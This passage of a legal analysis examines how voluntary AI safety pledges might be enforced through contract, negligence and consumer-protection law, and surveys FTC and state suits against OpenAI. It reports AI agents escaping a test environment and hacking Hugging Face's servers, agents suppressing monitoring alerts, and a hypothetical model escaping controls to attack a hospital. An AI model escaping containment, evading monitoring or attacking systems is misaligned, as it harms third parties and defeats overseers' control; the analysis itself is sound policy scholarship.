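The Act is more favorable to outsiders than American law when a contract doesn't specify whether they can sue. In 2003 a judge let a shipbroker enforce terms on its commission in contracts between shipowners and their customers. The contracts didn't specify whether the broker could sue, but the judge held that this was not enough to defeat its claim. Under *Goonewardene*, by contrast, the outsider has to persuade the court that its lawsuit would fit the parties' aims.

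But English judges limit which third parties can enforce a contract. In *Avraamides v Colwill* (2006), two men took over a bathroom company and agreed with it to pay its liabilities. A customer with a badly fitted bathroom could not enforce this agreement because it did not identify customers like him. In 2009 another judge held that a term purports to benefit someone only if benefiting them is one of the purposes of the bargain. It is not enough that they would be better off if the parties kept to it.

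The Accord mentions customers and the public. A customer could argue that customers are an identified class and that reassuring them was part of the Accord's purpose. The companies would answer that the audit clause gives many people confidence without benefiting anyone in particular. English law would also require an intention to be legally bound, which Trump's phrase "morally binding" makes harder to establish. A company worried about the Act can exclude it in one sentence, as English commercial contracts often do.

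Section 328 of the German Civil Code lets the parties to a contract give an outsider a direct right to demand performance. If they have not specified whether the outsider has this right, a judge infers it from the circumstances, especially the purpose of the contract. The promisor can raise the same defences against the outsider as against the promisee (section 334). The promisee can normally also demand performance for the outsider (section 335), so under German law one signatory might be able to enforce a promise made for customers' benefit.

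German courts have also developed a weaker kind of protection, in which an outsider to a contract cannot demand performance but can claim compensation for careless harm. In 1963 a girl slipped on a vegetable leaf while at a small supermarket with her mother and hurt her knee. She sued too late for a negligence claim, so her case depended on contract. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1976 that the shop's duties to the mother as a customer also protected the daughter, even though the mother had not yet paid for anything when the girl fell. The outsider must be about as exposed to the danger as the customer, and the customer must have a reason to care about the outsider's safety that the business could recognise. The family of someone who uses an AI model at home might qualify, but a hospital with no connection to any customer would not.

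### Taking on a duty by undertaking to help

A claimant in negligence has to show that the defendant had a duty to take care and breached it, and that the breach caused the claimant harm of a kind the law compensates. The claimant does not have to show that anyone intended to give them rights. A safety pledge could help prove the duty or the breach.

The law does not usually require people to protect strangers, but someone who begins to protect them may have to do it carefully. In 1951 a tug and its barge ran aground on an island off Louisiana, damaging the cargo, and the claimants blamed the Coast Guard for letting a lighthouse lamp go out. The Supreme Court held in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955) that the Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse, but once it chose to run one and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the lamp working or warn them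 that it was out.

Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* extends this idea to third parties. It covers someone who undertakes to provide a service to another person and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third party. If they carry it out carelessly, they are liable for physical harm to the third party, provided that:

- their carelessness increased the risk of harm; or
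- they had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the third party; or
- the harm happened because the other person or the third party relied on them.

A typical defendant is a safety inspector whom a factory owner hires to check machines that the owner's workers use. The Accord fits this pattern awkwardly. An outside auditor would be providing a service, but a company that audits its own model is taking care with its own product and isn't obviously providing a service to anyone else. In the Walmart case, the workers also argued that Walmart had undertaken to protect them. The judges disagreed, because Walmart had only reserved a right to cancel its orders, and any inspections it carried out were voluntary and created no duty.

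The claimant would also struggle to show an increased risk, because courts usually compare the risk with what it would have been if the defendant had undertaken nothing. After a tanker exploded in Philadelphia in 1974, claimants argued that the Coast Guard had been careless in its safety inspections. A federal appeals court held in *Patentas v. United States* (1982) that failing to reduce a danger is different from increasing it. Likewise, a model with unaudited controls is no more dangerous than it would have been if the company had never promised audits.

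Reliance is more promising in theory, because the injured person need not be the one who relied on the pledge. If the companies made their pledge to the government, and officials therefore decided not to test a model themselves, an injured hospital could point to the officials' reliance. The hospital would need evidence of a particular decision, such as a memo cancelling a planned test. The administration's general preference for light regulation would not be enough, since it predates the Accord.

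The companies' promise to meet and set standards might create a legal risk for them that has attracted little attention. In 2000 a Washington court upheld a verdict against the National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association, after a diver was paralysed in a pool. The Institute had published standards on which diving boards suited which pools, and the court held that this gave it a duty to the people who would use them. New Jersey's highest court reached a similar result in 1996 against an association of blood banks, whose standards had not called for a test that might have prevented a patient's HIV infection. Other courts have refused to hold associations liable, usually because they cannot force their members to comply. If the AI companies agreed on a careless standard for audits, someone injured by a badly audited model could try suing the industry body as well as the developer.

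### Pledges as evidence of reasonable care

An injured person can often sue for negligence without relying on the doctrine of undertakings. In the fire hydrant case, Cardozo also rejected the warehouse owner's negligence claim, because the water company had only failed to help and had not set a harmful force in motion. An AI company that releases a model which breaks into computers has set such a force in motion. It has a good argument about how far its duty extends, but it cannot claim that it only failed to help. The dispute would then be largely about whether the company took reasonable care, and its pledge would be useful evidence on that question.

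American courts ask what was reasonable as well as what was common, so a voluntary document such as the AI risk management guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology can influence a verdict even if no law requires companies to follow it. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugs that lost their coal barges in a 1928 storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied one. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs at fault anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) used the case in *Catastrophic Liability* to argue that "voluntary AI standards already carry legal force".

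In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the policy writer Peter Wildeford explains that courts often look at what similar companies do. If companies regularly take a precaution against a known risk, and experts think it a good one, it becomes best practice even before every company has adopted it. He draws on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who argued that existing negligence law can apply to an AI company whose carelessness lets its model create a damaging computer worm.

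The claimant can use one of these arguments whether or not outside audits are common. If every frontier developer already pays for them, as AI Central maintains, a company that skips one has departed from common practice, which is strong evidence against it. If most companies don't, the claimant can rely on *The T.J. Hooper* and use the Accord to show that six of the industry's leaders publicly recognised the danger and thought audits were worth having. A company that had called audits "critical" would have trouble persuading a jury that they were optional.

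A safety pledge has less legal force than a safety statute. In many states, breaking a safety statute establishes negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person. A broken pledge is at most evidence for the jury to weigh, and some judges won't allow even that. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a patron returning to his seat in the dark fell onto a woman in the audience, who cited the opera house's internal policy on helping latecomers. New York's highest court held that breaking a company's own rules is no evidence of negligence if those rules demand more than reasonable care.

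That rule makes sense because if claimants could use every high standard a company sets for itself against it, companies would set low ones or write them in the conditional. An AI company's lawyers may well have had this in mind when they saw the word "should". The danger seems smaller for a joint pledge, which is evidence of what a whole industry considers sensible, than for an opera house's policy, which is evidence only of its own ambitions. Keeping a pledge also benefits the company. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that thorough records of how a company managed its risks can considerably reduce its liability.

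Wildeford's main objection is that companies can abandon their commitments whenever they like and may face no consequences. This matters less in negligence than in contract. A company that publicly withdrew from the Accord a week before releasing its model would escape any contractual duty that depended on the Accord, but it would still have known about the danger. If several companies withdrew, however, the evidence of an industry consensus would weaken.

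### The arithmetic of a missed audit

Hand later put the question of reasonable care as a formula, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an audit costs $4 million and reduces the chance that a model escapes its controls from 3% to 2%. If an escape would do $500 million of damage, the audit prevents an average of $5 million in damage (1% of $500 million), which is more than it costs, so a reasonable company would pay for it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, so a jury would decide whether a reasonable company would have paid for the audit based on expert testimony.

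The claimant still has to prove that skipping the audit caused the harm, and the normal standard of proof is more likely than not. In the example, an audit would reduce the probability of a break-in from 3% to 2%, so it would prevent only one in three of the break-ins that happen without it. The hospital would therefore lose, even though the company was careless. If the audit reduced the probability to 1%, it would prevent two in three, and the hospital could win. Some American courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but they have mostly limited that rule to medical cases.

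A real claimant would try to avoid these averages with evidence about the particular model. For example, another company's auditor might have found the same flaw in a similar model, or the company's own staff might have reported it and expected an auditor to insist on a repair. The claimant would also have to show that the company would have acted on the auditor's report. That is easier under the Accord than it might be elsewhere, because the board committee is supposed to make sure problems get fixed. The public rarely sees this kind of evidence before a lawsuit begins, so the former employee in the example would be a valuable witness.

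### What each person could claim

In the first version of the missed-audit example, a negligence claim would fail because it requires harm and the unaudited model has done none. A user who feels cheated would have to rely on contract, and would face all the problems with beneficiary claims. Users also have their own contract with the company, its terms of service, but such terms often state that they are the whole agreement, which makes it difficult to add a White House pledge to them. A business customer that had negotiated a clause requiring audits, however, could enforce that clause without relying on the Accord. Other users would do better to argue under consumer-protection law that the company had misled them.

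A bystander and the hospital have even less of a claim in the first version. Both may face a slightly higher risk than if the company had done its audit, but courts don't normally award damages for that increase in risk. Harm that the whole public shares also raises separate questions about who may go to court.

In the second version, the model breaks into the hospital's computers. The hospital has no realistic contract claim, for the same reasons that Oakland and the warehouse owner lost, but it has a serious negligence claim. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reported incidents in testing before the companies signed, and the Accord's first layer mentions hacking, so the company could hardly argue that the attack was unforeseeable. A deliberate decision to skip the audit might even support punitive damages, which punish a defendant for knowingly disregarding other people's safety.

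The hospital's biggest problem could be the type of loss it suffered. Negligence law mainly covers injuries to people and damage to property, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company because they had lost customers. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The hospital would argue that wrecked computers are damaged property. If the model only locked some files, the company would reply that the machines still work, and courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as physical damage. The federal law against hacking lets some victims sue, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent design of software.

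One of the hospital's patients might have a stronger claim than the hospital. Suppose a patient was injured because the computers were down and doctors, unable to see the patient's scans, operated too late. The rule on financial loss would not apply, because the injury is physical. In a real case, criminals attacked the computers of a hospital in Mobile, Alabama, in 2019, and a mother whose baby died later sued the hospital. She alleged that staff had missed signs of the baby's distress because the monitors at the nurses' desk were not working. In the missed-audit example, the patient would have to prove a longer chain of causes, from the missed audit to the break-in to the delayed operation, and the company would blame the hospital for having no backup.

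In the second version, the company clearly owes its own customers a duty of care, but its terms of service usually cap what a harmed user can recover, often at roughly what they paid. In California a company generally can't use such a term to escape liability for gross negligence. The state's Supreme Court decided this in 2007, in a case about a girl who drowned at a city swimming programme after her mother had signed a release. A user would argue that knowingly skipping a safety check that the company had publicly called critical was an extreme departure from reasonable care, and the Accord is about the best evidence they could have for that argument.

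## A broken pledge as deception of the public

A user who cannot enforce the Accord as a contract may still be able to show that the company misled its customers. A consumer-protection claim depends on whether a business gave ordinary people a false impression of something they cared about, and it requires no exchange, promisee or intention to be legally bound. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Every state has a similar law, usually enforced mainly by the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer.

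### When a statement is deceptive

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a company acts deceptively if it makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably. The claim, omission or action must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

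In the first version of the missed-audit example, almost no one has a loss that a court could measure. That ruins a contract claim and rules out negligence, but it doesn't prevent a deception claim. The word "should" also weakens such a claim less, because the FTC judges the overall impression rather than each word on its own. A customer could reasonably conclude from the Accord's closing sentence that these companies have their controls audited. If Meta were the company that skipped its audit, Zuckerberg's firmer post about the Accord would be even easier to call misleading.

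Materiality is harder to prove. The company would argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of a pledge signed in Washington, which is surely true of most subscribers but less true of a bank or school that asks suppliers about safety testing before buying. The FTC could also cite the Accord's line about customer confidence, which is quite good evidence that the companies thought customers would care.

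The FTC has acted on joint pledges before. Between 2000 and 2015, American companies could voluntarily certify themselves as following the Safe Harbor principles, privacy rules agreed between the United States and the European Union. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to be certified, including many that had let their certification lapse.

Google's case is closer to the Accord, because it involved a code that rival companies had written for themselves. In 2012 the FTC accused Google of telling users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with advertising cookies, and then tracking them. Google belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an association of online advertising companies, whose code required members to disclose how they collected data. The FTC also charged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with that code. Google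 paid $22.5 million without admitting liability.

The FTC could demand that money because Google was already under a twenty-year order, issued in 2011 after complaints about its social network, Buzz. Among other things, the order forbids Google from misrepresenting its compliance with "any privacy, security, or any other compliance program" that a government or anyone else sponsors. If Google were the company in the missed-audit example, and had told customers that it was following the Accord, the FTC could argue that it had broken the 2011 order. Google would answer that the Accord, a single page with no procedure for checking compliance, is not a compliance programme. That is a fair answer, but Google would probably prefer not to have to rely on it.

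A third case involved TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals for websites to display and told the public that it reviewed every certified company once a year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The FTC did not have to show that any website with a seal had mishandled anyone's data. Likewise, if an AI developer broke a public pledge to audit its models, the FTC would not have to show that an unaudited model had done harm.

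### From investigation to penalty

An FTC case usually begins with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents or testimony. If the commissioners have reason to believe that the company broke the law, they can vote to bring a complaint. The company may contest it before an FTC judge, with appeals to the commissioners and then to a federal court. The FTC can also go straight to a federal court for an injunction. Most companies settle by accepting a consent order, in which they typically admit nothing but agree to follow certain rules for twenty years.

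Section 5 carries no fine for an ordinary first offence, but a company that breaks an FTC order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. Each day the company fails to do what the order requires counts as a separate violation.

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking a series of privacy promises. For example, Facebook had told users that they could restrict posts to their friends, but apps that those friends used could also collect the posts. It had also promised not to share personal information with advertisers, but did so. Facebook settled and paid nothing. The settlement order, which became final in August 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required an outside audit of its privacy programme every two years.

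In 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The FTC investigated and concluded that Facebook had violated the 2012 order, partly by letting apps continue to collect data about users' friends. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement as too weak. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did nothing to change the company's financial incentives.

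Seven years passed between the FTC's order against Facebook and the penalty. But the remedy would suit a missed audit very well, because the FTC has written audit requirements into its orders for decades, while a court enforcing a contract would hesitate to order an audit. Facebook's 2019 settlement required an independent assessor and an independent committee of the board, which closely resemble the Accord's third and fourth layers. Audits under an order can still miss problems, though. In 2017, before the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Facebook's outside auditor found its privacy controls effective.

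### Where the FTC's power runs out

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. In 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that consumers cannot sue under it, and other courts agree. Anyone may send the FTC a complaint, but nobody can make it act. Many state laws let private people sue over deception, with conditions that vary widely, and some groups have tried to sue AI companies under these laws.

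The commissioners' choices are also political. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so he helps both promote American AI and police the companies that make it. This might make him more eager to see companies respect the president's Accord, or more reluctant to announce that a signatory has ignored it.

The FTC has difficulty getting money for a first offence. Scott Tucker ran payday lending companies that told customers they would repay $390 on a $300 loan, then took as much as $975. A judge ordered him and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that award because the provision the FTC had relied on mentions injunctions but not money. The FTC can still seek money for consumers, but it must usually win a full case before its own judge and then prove in court that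 a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can also seek penalties from a company that knew the FTC had already condemned the same practice in a contested case. There has been no such case about AI safety pledges.

So a company that skipped a pledged audit for the first time would probably face an order but no fine. It would have saved the cost of the audit, and could see the order as an acceptable consequence of skipping it once.

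Vague claims are another problem, because courts don't punish sales talk that reasonable people do not rely on, such as an assurance that a car is the best on the road. They have often treated statements of corporate values the same way. Hewlett-Packard was promoting its strict code of ethics when its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over inaccurate expense reports. Shareholders sued for securities fraud, saying the code had misled them. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claim in 2017 because a code of ethics describes how people ought to behave and does not guarantee that they will. An AI company would cite that ruling to defend the word "should" in the Accord, even outside securities law. The ruling would be a poor defence of a claim with a number or a date in it, such as a statement that an outside auditor assesses the company's controls every year.

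The hardest limit on a deception claim is that a promise is a statement about the future, so a person who makes one sincerely and later changes his mind has not said anything false. An insincere promise can support a claim because it misrepresents what the speaker intends. In 1882 the directors of an English company borrowed money from the public, saying that they would use it to improve their buildings and buy horses and vans, when they really needed it to pay debts. The Court of Appeal held them liable in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), where Lord Justice Bowen explained that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. A claimant could use this rule if internal messages showed that a signatory of the Accord never planned to hire an auditor. Such messages are rare, and executives who sign pledges at the White House probably mean them at the time.

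The FTC could more simply look at what the company was still telling customers after it stopped keeping the promise. If its website mentions outside audits in the spring of 2027 and there has been no audit, the website misstates the company's current practice. The former employee in the example could prove most of this case with a few dated screenshots and the minutes of a meeting. If the company said nothing about the promise after signing it, the FTC would have to argue that the company should have corrected the impression it had created. That theory is legitimate, since omissions can count as deception, but it is weaker.

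A company that openly withdraws its pledge is mostly safe from deception claims concerning later customers. However, the FTC has objected to changing the terms for people who have already acted on the old ones. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, rented out customers' details after promising not to. It then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new policy to information it already held. In 2004 the FTC called the retroactive change an unfair practice. This precedent probably would not stop an AI company from revising its safety framework, because a subscriber who dislikes the new version can cancel, whereas Gateway's customers could not take their details back.

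This would do little for the hospital in the second version of the example, because it was never a customer and so nobody misled it. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, meaning those that cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed it to use this power against the Wyndham hotel group, whose weak security had let hackers in three times. The hospital's patients might count as injured consumers, but any order would govern the AI company's future conduct, and the hospital would still have to pay for its own repairs.

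### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer-protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation had begun in the summer, before the Accord. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, relying on a source quoted by Axios, reported that the FTC wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The same source said the FTC planned to question the companies' top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later.

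The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests it may be considering a deception case, which would require comparing what a company told the public with what the company did. An agency interested only in whether the safeguards were good enough would not need the advertisements. But the FTC has not accused either company of anything, and investigations like this often end without a complaint.

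### Florida's suit

State attorneys general moved faster, and Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. It also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes ten claims, including deception, unfairness, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida's test for deception is close to the FTC's and covers anything "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances".

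Florida relies on several kinds of statement by OpenAI, including claims about ChatGPT's usefulness, such as Altman's description of one version as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The two main safety assurances it quotes are that safety is "core to our mission", which was still on OpenAI's website when Florida sued, and a social media post claiming that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida contrasts these assurances with the suicide of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine after long conversations with the chatbot, and with two murder cases in the state in which it alleges that suspects had sought ChatGPT's advice.

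The post about teenagers is the stronger of the two because a parent could easily rely on it, and evidence about what ChatGPT tells teenagers can show whether it is true. A court may well treat the mission statement as sales talk. Florida tries to avoid that by arguing that OpenAI claimed to be devoted to safety while knowing that its chatbot often gave dangerous answers.

Another allegation is closer to the missed-audit example. Florida accuses OpenAI of "falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing". According to the complaint, OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and spent one week on evaluations that should have taken months. Members of its preparedness team later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". Florida adds that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation by experts and, for high-risk systems, by outside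 auditors. The state is using OpenAI's own safety framework as evidence that the company deceived the public. However, the complaint quotes no advertisement or post in which OpenAI told consumers how thoroughly it had tested GPT-4o, which leaves a gap in the deception claim.

Florida also describes an unkept pledge about resources. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of future, more powerful AI. The complaint alleges, citing a *New Yorker* investigation, that the team received 1% to 2%, much of it on the oldest machines. The specific number makes the promise hard to dismiss as sales talk, but OpenAI's July 2023 announcement referred to 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be spent over four years. The company dissolved the team in less than one year. Florida includes the episode as background on Altman's management and does not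 list the pledge among the deceptive statements, perhaps because few ChatGPT users would have chosen the product because of it.

The state wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, damages, and an order that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. A violation is wilful in Florida if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so the state need not prove intent to deceive. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from developing its technology while the case continued, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. OpenAI has denied that its products were connected to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, one of the two murder cases.

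### The eight suits of 14 October

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In early August, fifteen attorneys general complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had run the test without its usual guards against hacking and had not confirmed that the environment was sealed off (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

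Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All of their attorneys general are Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes, a Democrat. Each state filed in its own courts, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) noted in the legal publication Law360, so OpenAI has to defend eight similar cases under eight different laws. An early loss in one state would not bind the others.

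The states mainly claim that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it to be agreeable in ways that harmed children and other vulnerable people. They also call this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that damages the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Arizona's suit relies partly on ChatGPT's rating in Apple's App Store, where OpenAI listed it as suitable for users aged 13 and over. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, such a rating is useful evidence because it amounts to specific claims, for example that drug references and sexual content are infrequent.

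Most of the other statements are more general. Idaho and Arizona object to the image OpenAI cultivated of a responsible company whose product "puts safety first". In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, argued that this image led people to trust ChatGPT more, which brought in users, personal data and subscription revenue. This argument about materiality would apply equally to a safety pledge, because a company that wins customers through a false reputation for caution wins them unfairly.

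According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), the states are asking for civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly took from minors. The states also want the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports a demand that has little to do with children: a restriction on developing models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. It is hard to see how a judge in a consumer case would decide whether a model met that standard.

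OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users and would keep adding to them, and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Texas has filed a similar suit against OpenAI and Altman under its own deceptive trade practices law. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* gives no filing date, so it is unclear which suit came first. OpenAI gave nearly the same response to the Texas suit.

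### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His case is the closest to the subject of the joint pledges because it concerns how OpenAI tests its most advanced models, not what ChatGPT tells teenagers. It centres on the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly.

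Bonta makes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that anyone relied on it.

California disputes OpenAI's assurance that it carried out its tests under strict controls and with constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI was describing what it already did, so the assurance avoids the problem of promises about the future. It is also specific enough to be false. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that, after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. If the assurance and the admission cover the same tests,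 California has a good argument. OpenAI may say that the assurance was about testing in general, or that the controls it described existed but the agents got round them.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to target one company over a problem that every major AI lab had found. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to steps OpenAI had taken since July, including detailed reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents. Anthropic and Meta have had incidents of their own, but a company cannot defend itself against a charge of misleading people about a problem by showing that its rivals have the same problem.

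California wants injunctions, the return of money that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and its profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together. If each Californian who was likely to see a misleading statement counts as one, the total could reach billions. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, in a case where the trial judge had counted individual communications.

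California reached an agreement with OpenAI in 2025 on the company's restructuring, but the new suit rests on general consumer law. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" and "self-serving blog posts", along with some redacted messages. A state has an advantage here over customers and rival signatories, who cannot demand documents before they sue.

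As of early December 2026, there is no reported ruling on whether any of OpenAI's safety statements was deceptive.

### Why the states have not cited a joint pledge

Florida's 83-page complaint mentions neither the 2023 White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments, though OpenAI had joined both. None of the statements that news reports attribute to the later complaints comes from a joint pledge either. Florida sued before the Accord existed, and the Hugging Face attack happened two months before the signing, so nobody could have accused OpenAI of breaking the Accord in July. But plaintiffs could have cited the two older pledges, which were both about testing dangerous models.

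The states probably don't rely on the pledges because they have better evidence. A post telling parents that teenagers are safe reaches the people who buy the product, in words they understand. Few ChatGPT users have heard of the Seoul commitments. A state that relied on the pledges would have to prove that they mattered to consumers, and would likely have to argue over whether "should" and "as appropriate" promised anything. A joint pledge may still be useful as supporting evidence. It could show that OpenAI knew what careful testing involved, and that its reassurances about testing concerned something it had publicly agreed was important.

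The first suit to cite the Accord may well concern a company's later statements about it. For example, a company that announces in January that it has met the December deadline for hiring an auditor will be making a factual claim, and at least nine attorneys general are already watching the subject.

### Does enforcement encourage pledges or discourage them?

In a 2012 report on privacy, the FTC said it would look favourably on companies that followed strong voluntary codes, and would use the law against deception to take action against those that joined a code and did not abide by it. On this view, a public pledge gives the agency something to enforce even if Congress never agrees on how to test a frontier model. If companies describe their own testing, the FTC only has to check whether the description is true. Two law professors, Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, argued in 2014 that the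 FTC's privacy settlements had grown into something like a body of common law, which companies studied to learn what they had to do.

The attorneys general who sued in October have less faith in voluntary measures. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes Kansas's Kris Kobach complaining that AI companies "are asked to police themselves" and that OpenAI had done "a very poor job" of it. Deception law can't fully address this complaint, because it only holds a company to its own claims about itself. A developer that admits it does no outside testing deceives nobody. The deception part of Kobach's suit depends on OpenAI having claimed to be safe, and would have been harder to bring against a more candid company.

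One worry is that enforcement teaches companies to promise and disclose less. The best-known evidence comes from Nike. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of using sweatshops, and it responded with press releases and letters describing good conditions in its suppliers' factories. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued, alleging that the statements were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, where the constitution protects even mistaken speech. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech, which the state may punish if it is misleading. Nike then declined to publish its next corporate responsibility report. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it, and Nike settled for $1.5 million.

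Something similar may be happening with climate promises. The climate consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 companies in 2022, and nearly a quarter of those with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicise them. The survey can't show how much of this was due to fear of lawsuits and how much to fear of bad press.

California's suit gives AI companies some reason to react as Nike did. Bonta draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that some of its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. He also cites a research paper, published a month later, in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed that Bonta sued the company that published these findings. If they respond by advising researchers not to write up bad results, everyone else will know less about the risks.

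The worry that enforcement discourages pledges is reasonable, but the effect depends on what a pledge is worth to the company that makes it. Suppose a developer already pays for audits, and announcing them would bring in $20 million of extra business but carry a 5% chance of a $50 million penalty for some slip. The expected cost is $2.5 million, so the developer should still make the pledge. If the announcement would bring in only $2 million, it should not. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that enforcement mainly discourages pledges that customers do not value.

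If breaking a pledge carries no penalty, a developer that does not want to pay $4 million for an audit can announce one, collect the $20 million and skip the audit, risking only an order not to repeat the deception. Customers who know this have little reason to believe any developer's announcement, including an honest one. A developer that does audit its models would therefore gain from a credible threat of penalties, because its pledge would then set it apart from its rivals.

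By choosing its targets carefully, a regulator can reduce the risk that companies will disclose less. Punishing a company for a reassuring claim that its own staff knew was false encourages other companies to make accurate claims. Using a frank research paper as evidence gives them a reason to publish fewer papers, even when the paper helps show that a claim really was misleading. California did both, and the second may do more harm than Bonta's office expects. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of concealing how many incidents there were, so a company that read the complaint carefully would not conclude that saying nothing is safe.

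In 2005 Nike published a responsibility report again. It included a list of more than 700 factories that made its products, which let outsiders check its claims.

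## Who may sue on behalf of the public

California once let any person bring an unfair-competition case on behalf of the general public. Marc Kasky sued Nike this way in 1998 without claiming that its statements had caused him any loss, and he didn't need to have bought its shoes. Voters ended that arrangement in 2004. Someone who reads in a newspaper today that an AI company missed an audit it had promised, and objects, would first have to show a court what they had personally lost.

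Showing a personal injury is hard when a company owes a duty to everybody. Suppose that skipping a promised audit adds one in a million to each American's chance of a serious injury. With about 340 million Americans, that means roughly 340 extra injuries, which most people would call a disaster. But nobody can tell in advance who will be injured, and each person's added risk is tiny. A judge who considers the claimants one at a time would therefore find that each has very little to complain about.

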